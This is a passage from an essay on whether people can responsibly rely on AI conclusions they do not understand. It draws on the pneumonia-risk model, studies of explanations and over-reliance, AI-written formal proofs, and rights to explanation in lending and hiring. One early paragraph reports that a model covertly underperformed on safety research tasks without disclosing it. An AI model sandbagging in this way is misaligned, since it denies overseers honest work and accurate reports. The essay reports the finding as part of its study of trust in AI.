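The researchers were right to be suspicious. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. The graphs showed that the model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that nobody had noticed the pattern for chest pain in the 1990s because the readable program had no rule about it. The researchers believe the old network had learned the pattern anyway.

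A defender of tested accuracy can reply that the network correctly estimated how likely patients were to die *with the usual care*, which could be learned from the records. It would have been wrong about who would die without that care, so the remedy would be to use AI only for decisions on which people have tested it. This policy is sensible, and it would have kept the network out of admission decisions until somebody had run a trial. But the trial might have revealed the fault only after asthma patients had gone home and died. The researchers found the danger before anyone was harmed because they read the rules and understood asthma. Without that understanding, they might have mistaken the rule about asthma for a discovery.

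Many AI systems now do a wide range of work, and a good record on one kind of task supports trust on another only if the system behaves the same way on both. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable.

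### When a reviewer makes things worse

Having a person check an AI's answers and override the ones she thinks are wrong improves accuracy only if she overrides more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. If a reviewer overrides 30 of its 50 errors but also 70 of its correct answers, the score falls to 950 + 30 − 70 = 910. If she overrides the same 30 errors but only 20 correct answers, it rises to 960.

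Overriding the AI on a yes-or-no question improves the expected score only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. Since this AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the reviewer needs strong evidence against an answer before she rejects it. Her job gets harder as the AI improves. If she catches 30 of its 50 errors, she improves the score as long as she wrongly overrides fewer than 30 of the 950 correct answers, or about 3%. If the AI gets 990 right and she still catches 60% of its errors, she catches only six, so she improves the score only if she wrongly overrides fewer than six of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.6%.

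These sums treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 10. If the AI clears a scan and the reviewer thinks the chance of cancer is p, the expected harm is 10p if she accepts the answer and 1 − p if she overrides it. She should override whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. She will then often be right to override answers that turn out to be correct, even though fewer of the final answers may be correct.

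The reviewer also matters when a hospital chooses between programs. Suppose a second program gets only 930 answers right, but doctors can follow its reasoning. If that helps them override 40 of its errors and only 15 of its correct answers, they end up with 955 correct answers, more than the more accurate program achieves either alone or with a careless reviewer. Critics of the case for accuracy are right that the benefit to patients depends on what doctors do with a program's answers. A trial would need to test whether doctors really do better with the readable program. Requiring a human overseer by law does not guarantee better results.

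Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center face this choice several times a day. They can see DeepMind's forecasts, yet their own five-day tracks have been less accurate on average. This is partly deliberate. Computer models can shift back and forth from one run to the next, and Local 10 explains that the center gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes, because people cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

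Dan Brown, who heads operations there, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists use their experience to decide which models best capture a storm and how to blend them. Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to a standard blend of forecasts improved the blend's predictions of storm tracks by 28% on average. The model helped so much partly because its errors differed from those of the physics-based models. When independent models disagree, a forecaster also has a reason to be cautious, even if she cannot tell which is wrong.

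### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Seeing why an AI gave an answer might help a reviewer reject more of its errors and fewer of its correct answers. Researchers have tested this many times, with mostly disappointing results. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

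Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found something similar with professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who were struggling to breathe. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing an AI's diagnoses raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when pictures showed which parts of the X-ray the AI had used. Deliberately biased versions of the AI, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the pictures and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians could have noticed from the pictures that something was wrong, but seeing them did little to prevent mistakes.

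Chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent prose, seem to have the same effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reviews earlier work in which explanations made people rely on AI more, while expressions of uncertainty made them rely on it less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. In one, explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or the explanations were inconsistent. The other study tested three ways of making people more careful. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some cases but generally did not improve decisions overall, presumably because people also rejected more right answers.

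A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured how often people followed an AI's advice when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Explanations improved this by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

People can score better without getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and people reject 20% of its answers at random. They will accept 640 right answers and reject 40 wrong ones, so they will be right in 680 cases. If explanations only make them more trusting, so that they reject 10%, they will be right in 720 + 20 = 740 cases, but they will also accept 20 more wrong answers. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same increase in trust would lower their score.

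The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which people classified either census records or short biographies with an AI's help. Showing them similar examples improved their overall performance, but highlighting the features that had influenced the AI did not. One possible reason is that similar examples are evidence about the answer itself, whereas highlights show what the AI used but not whether it was right to use it. If the AI labels a person a surgeon but the most similar biographies belong to dentists, the reader has a specific reason to doubt the label.

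*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, divides the remedies for relying too much on AI into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The experiments give more support to showing people evidence they can check than to explaining the AI's reasoning. But someone can read an explanation and still be unable to say what would change if the facts were different, so these results do not show that understanding is useless. Few of these studies gave people the time or training that Bryce Kerr had when he filled in the details of an AI's proof. Still, the studies do show that an institution cannot make its staff rely on AI responsibly just by adding an explanation to each answer.

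### Understanding a system's limits

Durán and Jongsma suggest a position between demanding an explanation for every conclusion and asking only for a good record. Doctors need not fully understand an algorithm, but they should know its limitations. In the same way, the harbour master would need to understand when the forecasting model is reliable, but not why this storm will turn.

This fits her case well. She can learn that the model predicts a storm's track more reliably than its strongest winds, that a sudden change in one run may disappear in the next, and that disagreement with other models is a warning sign. Unless she had a meteorologist's training, knowing this would improve her decisions more than a lecture on the winds that steer storms.

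Knowing a system's limits takes more than memorising its test scores. ecancer notes that the Swedish trial took place in one country, with one type of scanner, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. A hospital manager may know that the AI group found 80.5% of cancers at screening and still assume that trainees with a different scanner would do equally well, because she does not understand what the result depended on. By the tests that Grimm and Hills propose, she would have to be able to say how the result might change with a different scanner or different staff, or at least recognise that the trial does not show this. So this middle position does require a person to understand why the *system* can be trusted.

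The pneumonia program is a harder case. A doctor could have followed a label that read "not for patients with asthma" without knowing the reason for it. The label would have protected those patients, but not patients with a history of chest pain. To identify this second group, somebody had to work out that asthma patients survived because of their treatment, and then ask who else had received special care. Nobody could have discovered the program's limits by studying its accuracy alone, because those limits depended on facts about medicine.

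It does not follow that every doctor who uses such a program must be able to do this. A hospital can rely on a few people who understand the data to tell the others what to avoid. But those few will miss things, and the doctors and nurses who see the patients are most likely to notice. A nurse who sees a low risk score for a man who can hardly breathe should be able to tell that something is wrong. She needs to understand pneumonia to do this, but she does not need an explanation of the score.

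She also needs to understand what will happen if she acts. Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in an AI's result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In their example, an algorithm finds that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put the baby's safety first, and both could accept that the algorithm is reliable. To choose, a doctor has to know what the infection and the drugs can each do to the baby, and how to weigh those dangers.

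When people can check a conclusion directly, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, they need to understand the limits of the check rather than those of the AI. With that change, the middle position holds in mathematics too.

A model's track record is less helpful in cases outside the model's known limits. If a storm is stronger than any in the training data, a harbour master who understands those limits will realise that the record is weak evidence about this storm. Another model might provide a check, but perhaps not a good one if it was trained on the same history. A meteorologist who can explain from the surrounding winds why the storm should turn would give her evidence that the record cannot. If there is no meteorologist to ask, she can still close the port, because closing it needlessly would cost £1 million and leaving it open could cost £20 million, but she would then be acting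 out of caution and no longer relying on the model's success with other storms.

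## Can people answer for acting on a conclusion they do not understand?

If the harbour master closed the port and the storm then passed well out to sea, she would have to justify her decision to the shipowner who had lost a day's trade. She might find this hard even if she had acted reasonably, because she does not know why the model predicted that the storm would turn.

### What it means to owe someone reasons

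The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that people are responsible for those of their attitudes that depend on their judgement about reasons. It makes sense to ask the harbour master why she believes the storm will turn, or why she intends to close the port, but not to ask for her reasons for being hungry, because hunger has causes but does not rest on reasons. Angela Smith builds an account of responsibility on this idea. In her best-known example, someone forgets a close friend's birthday without choosing to. The friend can still ask for an explanation, because what people remember usually reflects what they care about. For Smith, being morally responsible for something just is being open to this sort of request, and a good enough reply can show that no blame is due.

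David Shoemaker thinks answerability is only one kind of responsibility. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quote his definition of another kind, accountability, which makes a person a fitting target for anger or gratitude because of the regard she showed for others. The shipowner can criticise the harbour master's judgement if she weighed the evidence badly, and he can also be angry with her if she never considered what closing the port would cost him. In practice answerability and accountability tend to go together, since an official inquiry will ask her for her reasons and then decide whether to penalise her.

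Blame also depends on what a person knew. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, takes two conditions for responsibility from Aristotle, control and knowledge. Baum and colleagues illustrate the knowledge condition with a woman who turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for flicking the switch but not directly responsible for the electrocution, because she was in no position to know she was causing it.

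Ignorance is a poor excuse when a person should have known better. Suppose an electrician writes to warn a woman that a switch is dangerous, and she throws the letter away unread. If she then uses the switch and it harms her neighbour, the neighbour's family could fairly blame her. Similarly, a person who relies on an AI may have to answer for what she failed to find out about it, as well as for what she did with what she knew.

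### The argument that answering takes understanding

To answer for an act is to give one's reasons for it. Suppose a shipowner asks the harbour master why she closed the port, and she replies that the system predicted a storm. If closing the port was right, it was right because of the weather, not because of the prediction. Her reply therefore seems to leave out the reasons that matter. On this argument, a person who does not understand why a conclusion is true cannot properly answer for acting on it.

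Baum and colleagues apply a version of this argument to a manager called Herbert, who decides which job applicants to keep considering, with advice from an AI system. Because the system is biased against Black women, it recommends rejecting an applicant called April. An outside body has accredited the system, so Herbert justifiably believes it is fair and follows its recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, and perhaps nobody is. If the system had given its reasons, Herbert could have known what he was doing. Even an indirect clue might have been enough. For example, if he had seen that the ranking was based on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black.

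In a second version, Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April in his top three because of her grades, experience and command of a foreign language, but the system does not put her in its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon move on to better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without an explanation, and Baum and colleagues think that whatever he does will then be arbitrary. An explanation could help him find out whether his ranking differs from the system's because of the facts each relied on, such as how much experience April has, or because of how much weight each gave those facts.

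Baum and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If Herbert agrees with an unexplained recommendation, he does not need it. If he disagrees and his own reasons are not conclusive, he has no good way to decide, so he cannot bear the responsibility the company assigned him.

Robbins, a critic of rules that would require AI to be explicable, thinks that explanations help only people who already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision. He argues that such people could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need AI. This does not seem to follow, because judging a reason when one sees it is much easier than listing all the good ones in advance. Herbert can recognise a postcode as a bad reason for rejecting someone, though he could not write down a complete rule for ranking applicants.

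### Answering for the decision to rely

The better reply to Baum and colleagues is that evidence can be a reason. A harbour master who says she closed her port because the barometer was falling has given a good reason, even though a falling barometer does not make a storm dangerous. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this. John Broome holds that a reason for an act is something that helps explain why a person ought to do it, while Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star hold that it is evidence that she ought to do it. On Broome's view, the harbour master who cites the model has referred to her reasons without being able to state them all, whereas on Kearns and Star's view she has stated one of them.

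The shipowner can question her decision even if philosophers have not settled this. He can ask her how often the model has been right about similar storms, whether other models agreed, what she thought the risk was, and what she expected a closure to cost. She can answer all of these questions, and he can dispute her answers. If she can only cite the system's output, that is a bad answer, as it would be if she cited a falling barometer with no idea whether it worked.

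Herbert's dilemma also looks easier to resolve once he has evidence about the system. Suppose he and the system each judge 100 applicants to be suitable or unsuitable, and they disagree about 20. If each is right about 80 of the 100, each must be right in ten of the disagreements, so their records give him no reason to prefer either verdict. If the system is right about 90 and Herbert about 80, the system must be right in 15 of the 20, and he would have a good reason to defer to it. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can sometimes settle the matter, but add that the two records may be equally good and that a record can be hard to establish for a task like hiring. The second problem is serious, because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. But Herbert has options besides obeying the system or overruling it. He could treat the disagreement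 as a reason to interview April, which would make use of the system's advice without being arbitrary.

The reply is weaker against Baum and colleagues' first version. Suppose Herbert has excellent evidence that the applicants the system recommends do well in their jobs. That is a reason to think it picks good employees, but not a reason to think it treats Black women fairly, and April's complaint is about fairness. Evidence of correctness helps a person answer only for the respect in which it shows the conclusion to be correct. This is one reason why mathematics is an easier case than hiring. A theorem only has to be true, whereas a decision to reject someone can be profitable and still wrong her. (What Herbert owes April is a further matter.)

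Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned with blame. They show that Herbert may not be to blame for discriminating if he could not have known about it. But people can still ask him why he relied on a system that gave no reasons, what the accreditation had tested and whether anyone had checked for bias. If he has good answers, he has answered for his decision. Otherwise, his ignorance is partly his own fault, and he can no longer use the light-switch defence.

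A person who acts on an AI's conclusion may therefore have to answer for three things: her *decision to rely* on it, given what was at stake; her *choice of check*, meaning why she thought a given test or record was evidence for what she needed to know; and the *content* of the conclusion, meaning why it is true. The argument from reason-giving is right about content, since the harbour master cannot explain why the storm should turn if she does not understand why. But she can answer for relying on the forecast, and for her choice of check if she understands what the model's record shows.

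### What a responsible thinker could defend to others

Catherine Elgin's account of responsible thinking helps show when such answers are good enough. Elgin adapts Immanuel Kant's idea that moral agents should think of themselves as making laws together for a community they all belong to. In her version, inquirers jointly make the standards for what they may accept. A responsible thinker accepts only what she could defend to the others by standards they could all endorse. A chemist who throws out a reading because it spoils her result fails this test even if the reading was faulty, because no group of chemists who wanted to learn anything would agree to let each member discard whatever was inconvenient.

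This need not favour the argument for understanding, even though Elgin thinks understanding is what inquirers mainly seek, because people can jointly endorse standards for accepting things they cannot explain. Mathematicians could agree to accept a theorem once experts have vetted its formal statement and several independent checkers have passed its proof. The rule applies to everybody's proofs, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. A mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on this basis can defend her decision to any colleague who asks.

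Such standards can change quickly. In June 2026, a mathematician could have defended relying on Lean's official kernel alone. After the kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, that defence became much weaker, because she should have heard about the bug and could easily have run a second checker.

Elgin's test rules out some reliance that a good record might seem to allow. If a company says its model is 99% accurate but lets nobody see the tests, a user who repeats the figure cannot defend it to anyone who doubts it, however accurate the model is.

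The test also requires understanding in a way the reply leaves out, because people who make standards together must be able to tell whether a standard is good. A group who could run Lean but knew no number theory could explain why they trusted the checkers, but they would have to trust someone else to judge whether the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. So Elgin's view supports the reply for an individual, provided her community includes people who understand the subject well enough to criticise the standards she relies on.

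### Who answers for an AI-found proof?

Mathematicians began writing standards of this kind before the Riemann proof appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), dated 2 June, came out of a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its recommendations, which are not binding, are that authors disclose the automated tools they used and give neither credit nor responsibility to a machine. Under the declaration, responsibility for the correctness of published work that relied on such tools "remains exclusively with the human authors".

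Publishers had already adopted similar rules. In 2023 arXiv, the online archive where most mathematicians first post their papers, told authors not to list AI tools as co-authors. It also told them that anyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were generated. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said that year that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

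In one sense, these rules can make someone responsible for a proof she does not understand. If someone found an invalid step in the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge would have to withdraw his claim and accept the damage to his reputation, whether or not he could have spotted the mistake himself. This kind of responsibility resembles that of a loan guarantor, who has to pay if the borrower defaults but is not expected to explain how the borrower spent the money.

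Baum and colleagues argue that people take more care over a decision if they know others can hold them responsible for it, which is a good reason to want a guarantor. In mathematics this works even for an author who cannot follow the proof. She can still vet the statement, run several checkers and release the code so that others can do the same, and she can answer for all of that. Alpöge, too, can answer for relying on his proof and for how he and others checked it, without having mastered the mathematics behind it.

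The Leiden Declaration also makes authors responsible for citing earlier work completely and accurately. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that a step follows but cannot identify who first thought of it. An author has to recognise an idea to credit it properly, and she can hardly do that in 17 million lines she has not understood. Alper and colleagues allow for this by asking authors to say explicitly when they cannot trace their sources. An author could trace those sources only by understanding the proof better.

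Authors of joint papers often cannot explain each other's sections, as a defender of unread proofs might point out, but the medical editors' rules expect each author to be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part. A reader with a question about the statistics can therefore take it to the statistician. If an AI wrote the difficult part, the author can pass on its answers to readers' questions, but she cannot vouch for them unless she can check them.

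Alper and colleagues suggest that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-found proofs. This would give readers somebody who could answer for the content, as Khanna, Putterman and Song presumably can for the spanning-tree algorithm they simplified. The requirement could also backfire, because a written description is a further claim that the formal check does not cover, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code shows. An author who publishes checked code and admits that she cannot explain it can defend everything she has claimed, but not if she adds a fluent AI-written description that she does not understand. A rule that required descriptions should therefore also require that the people who sign them can answer questions about them.

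The declaration's influence outside universities is unclear. De Toffoli and Duede report that many people think AI companies have disregarded several of its guidelines, including those on open science and human authorship.

### The engineer and the unread proof

Engineers have to ship products, so they have less time than mathematicians to argue about what an author should be able to explain. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as reading a file or unpacking an archive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such proofs used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the journalist Tom Smith (*Claude Writes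 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of more or less random inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Such tests can find bugs but can't rule them out. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into formal statements that the program would exit normally on *every* input up to a certain size. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

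The proof of a program can be too long for anyone to be expected to read. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At 50 lines a page and ten minutes a page, someone reading eight hours a day would need about 250 days to finish it.

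Suppose an engineer builds one of these libraries into her company's product because of the proof. She has not read the proof and could not explain to a customer why no input can crash the library. This is not much of a failing. Engineers have always shipped other people's code without fully understanding it, usually on the evidence of tests far weaker than this proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He does not mind if the AI produces nonsense along the way, since the checker will reject any invalid proof.

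What she does have to answer for is whether the proof was the right check for her product. The limits given by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and by OpenNET are quite narrow:

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code) | Other bugs, such as wrong answers |
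| 239 points at which the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time, with the library built in | Programs that run several tasks at once, or load the library separately when they start |
| A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Other processors, and real hardware that misbehaves |

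A library that read every document as blank would never crash, so it could satisfy such a proof. If the engineer's product runs on a phone with a different kind of processor and handles several documents at once, the proof is at best indirect evidence about it. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Where Claude patched a program before proving anything about it, the proof applies only to the patched version, so the engineer also has to check which version she is using.

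If the product then fails because two tasks interfered with each other, "the library was formally verified" is a bad answer. The engineer should have known that the proof did not cover this kind of failure, because she could have read what it covered without understanding the proof itself. If an undiscovered bug in Rocq's kernel caused the failure instead, her answer would be much better. She had relied on a widely used checker for exactly the property she needed, and nobody could reasonably have expected her to do more.

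Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have verified of which program. He points out that someone needs to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker, but not the proofs. The Anthropic project worked with compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so people don't have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the project's models of the processor and of Linux.

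In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument against program verification. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read its proof, discuss it, teach it and use it in other work, not just because the proof exists. They argued that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs, so such proofs could not earn the same confidence. Gavran (2026) returns to their argument in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* and observes that AI agents have increased the need for some such assurance about programs, because the agents write programs that people do not understand.

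The 1979 argument now seems wrong about the steps of a proof, which a machine can check better than a seminar could. It still applies to the statement being proved and the definitions, which people have to judge, though tests can help. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of the Python language, along with a proof that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. No proof could show that the description was right, so Claude's interpreter was compared with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs, according to OpenNET. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all on known borderline cases.

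The part that people need to read can be a manageable length. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. By the same calculation as before, those would fill 520 pages and take about eleven working days to read. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against a specification that people had approved.

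Most engineers will not spend eleven days on this, and they don't all have to. They can rely on a specialist to read the trusted lines, as mathematicians rely on the experts who checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. But everyone who uses a library may assume that somebody else has read those lines. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software in the world by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and the number of people who can review a specification has surely not grown as fast. An engineer who has not read the specification should at least be able to name someone who has.

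## What explanation is owed to the people a decision affects?

Herbert rejected April's job application on the advice of an accredited AI system. He may have a good answer for his employer if he can show that the system usually picks the right people. But April could believe everything he says about its record and still feel that he had not answered her. If he tells her only that the system is right nine times out of ten, she cannot tell whether it was wrong about her, whether it used the wrong grades, or whether it is worth applying again next year.

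### Why reliability may not be enough

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people in April's position have a right to more. She bases this right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adapt their behaviour to the decision-makers' rules. On her account, an interest supports a right if it is weighty, widely shared and under standing threat, and if others can protect it without an undue burden. She is mainly concerned with institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Someone who dislikes a baker can buy bread elsewhere, but few people can do without an employer, a bank or a tax office.

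Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation would tell April which rules the company applied and which facts about her led to the result. A normative explanation would tell her why the company thinks those rules are justified. She could use the first to discover that the system had recorded the wrong grade, or to learn that a second language would help next time. She could use the second to object that a postcode is a bad reason to reject anyone. The system's overall record would not help her do any of this. Without these explanations, the company would also lose a useful check on its decisions, since April knows her own history better than Herbert does.

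Sometimes, though, requiring an explanation would make decisions unacceptably worse. An explanation is useful to April only if it is true and she can check it. A lender with fixed criteria can easily provide one, but an editor choosing between novels may judge well without being able to say what she looks for. If she had to choose by rules that writers could check, she would probably choose worse books. Vredenburgh's argument therefore seems strongest where an institution can settle its criteria in advance.

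Seth Lazar, who works on the political philosophy of AI, thinks that powerful institutions owe explanations to the whole political community. According to a summary from his research group, MINT Lab (*Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*), he argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it if need be. Accurate decisions do not meet this requirement, because power can be illegitimate even when those who hold it decide well. If a tax office let an opaque model choose whom to investigate, citizens would want to know whether officials had the authority to use it and were following fair procedures. They could not learn this from knowing that the office was catching more fraud.

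A public explanation of this sort might do little for a taxpayer with a mistake in her file. But even if the office sent every taxpayer a clear letter about her own file, nobody would learn from the letters that it was investigating poor districts more often. Lazar's argument therefore supports a duty in addition to the one Vredenburgh defends.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have *duties of consideration* to people even before anyone asks for an explanation. These duties concern both the evidence decision-makers use and how they respond to it. Suppose a parole board follows an accurate system that, unknown to the board, marks prisoners down if their families rarely visit. The board might well think it unfair to keep a man in prison because his parents live far away. If its members cannot find out what the system's advice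 depends on, they cannot tell whether they have considered him properly, even if he never asks why they refused him. On this view the board members need some understanding themselves, whereas Vredenburgh and Lazar focus on what other people need to know.

### Is the demand a double standard?

People accept many human decisions without much explanation. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics of opaque AI hold it to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. A recruiter may sincerely say that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience when his accent actually put her off. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that people expect more of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research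 Young (2022) describes, similarly think we are less troubled by unexplained decisions from judges, recruiters and doctors because we wrongly believe we understand how these people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that even if AI is no more opaque than people, it could still be a worry because it is opaque in a very different way. This seems right. We have long experience of how officials go wrong, through prejudice, tiredness or favours to friends, and we have rules and appeals to deal with these failures. But few people would have guessed that a program might tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

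In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans. Scale seems a good reason for this. A prejudiced loan officer can harm only the applicants she handles, and they can try another bank. If most banks use the same model, those banks may all refuse the same person.

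The objection also leaves open which standard should change. If recruiters rarely give honest reasons, perhaps they should give better ones. Vredenburgh's argument applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. A machine's output may even be easier to explain accurately than a person's decision. An engineer can test whether April's postcode affected the result by changing it and running the system again, which isn't possible with Herbert because nobody can make him forget her postcode.

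*No right to an explanation* argues more generally that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, because an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to provide or outweighed by other considerations. One might say, for example, that if April only wants a fair and accurate decision, an independent auditor could protect her better than a letter she has to interpret herself. Auditors would be better placed than April to find out that a system marks down Black women, since the pattern shows only across many applications. But they would be unlikely to notice that her file contains somebody else's exam results. A company that wants to catch both kinds of mistake needs to explain its decisions as well as have them audited.

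### What a refused borrower can do with an explanation

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, a lender who refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule, told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their algorithm was too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself.

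The official commentary on the rule describes ways to pick the main reasons when a lender uses a points system. In one, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed.

Suppose a lender starts everyone at 40 points. It adds one point for each $1,000 of income and two for each year at the current address, then subtracts one for each $1,000 of debt and eight for each missed payment on record. An applicant needs 60 points to pass. One woman scores as follows:

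| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Income of $32,000 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| Debt of $9,000 | −9 | −10 | +1 |
| Two missed payments | −16 | −5 | −11 |
| One year at her address | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 49 | 61 | −12 |

If the lender tells her only that she scored 49 and needed 60, she learns how far short she fell. She might look for a lender with a lower pass mark, but she cannot tell whether the score is based on a mistake or how to raise it.

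A list of reasons would include missed payments and length of residence. She remembers missing only one payment, so she asks to see her credit record, finds that the other one listed belongs to someone with the same name, and can now have it corrected. She can also object that counting length of residence is unfair to people who move for work. But the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the letter may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She also does not know how much each factor mattered. If she corrects her record and reapplies immediately, she will score 57 and the lender will refuse her again.

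The lender could instead tell her what would have changed the result. With no missed payments she would have scored 65, and with an income of $43,000 she would have scored exactly 60. Both statements are true, but the first is more useful because it would probably lead her to the mistake in her record. If she heard only the second, she might spend years looking for a better-paid job without finding one. Once she has corrected the record, it is most useful for her to know that she needs three more points, which she can get by paying off $3,000 of debt or staying two more years at the same address.

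So she needs the reasons to contest the decision, and she needs to know what would have changed it so that she can plan. With both, she understands why the lender refused her, but she may still not understand why people who move often are worse risks, if they are. The lender may not understand this either, and may know only that such borrowers have repaid less often. That is some reason to consider how often applicants move, but Vredenburgh would also want the lender to justify doing so.

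A lender that uses a points system can easily explain its decisions. If it uses an opaque model instead, it has to work out the reasons by another method, and may give an applicant a simplified explanation that misleads her about how much debt she must repay to qualify.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European applicants rely mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires.

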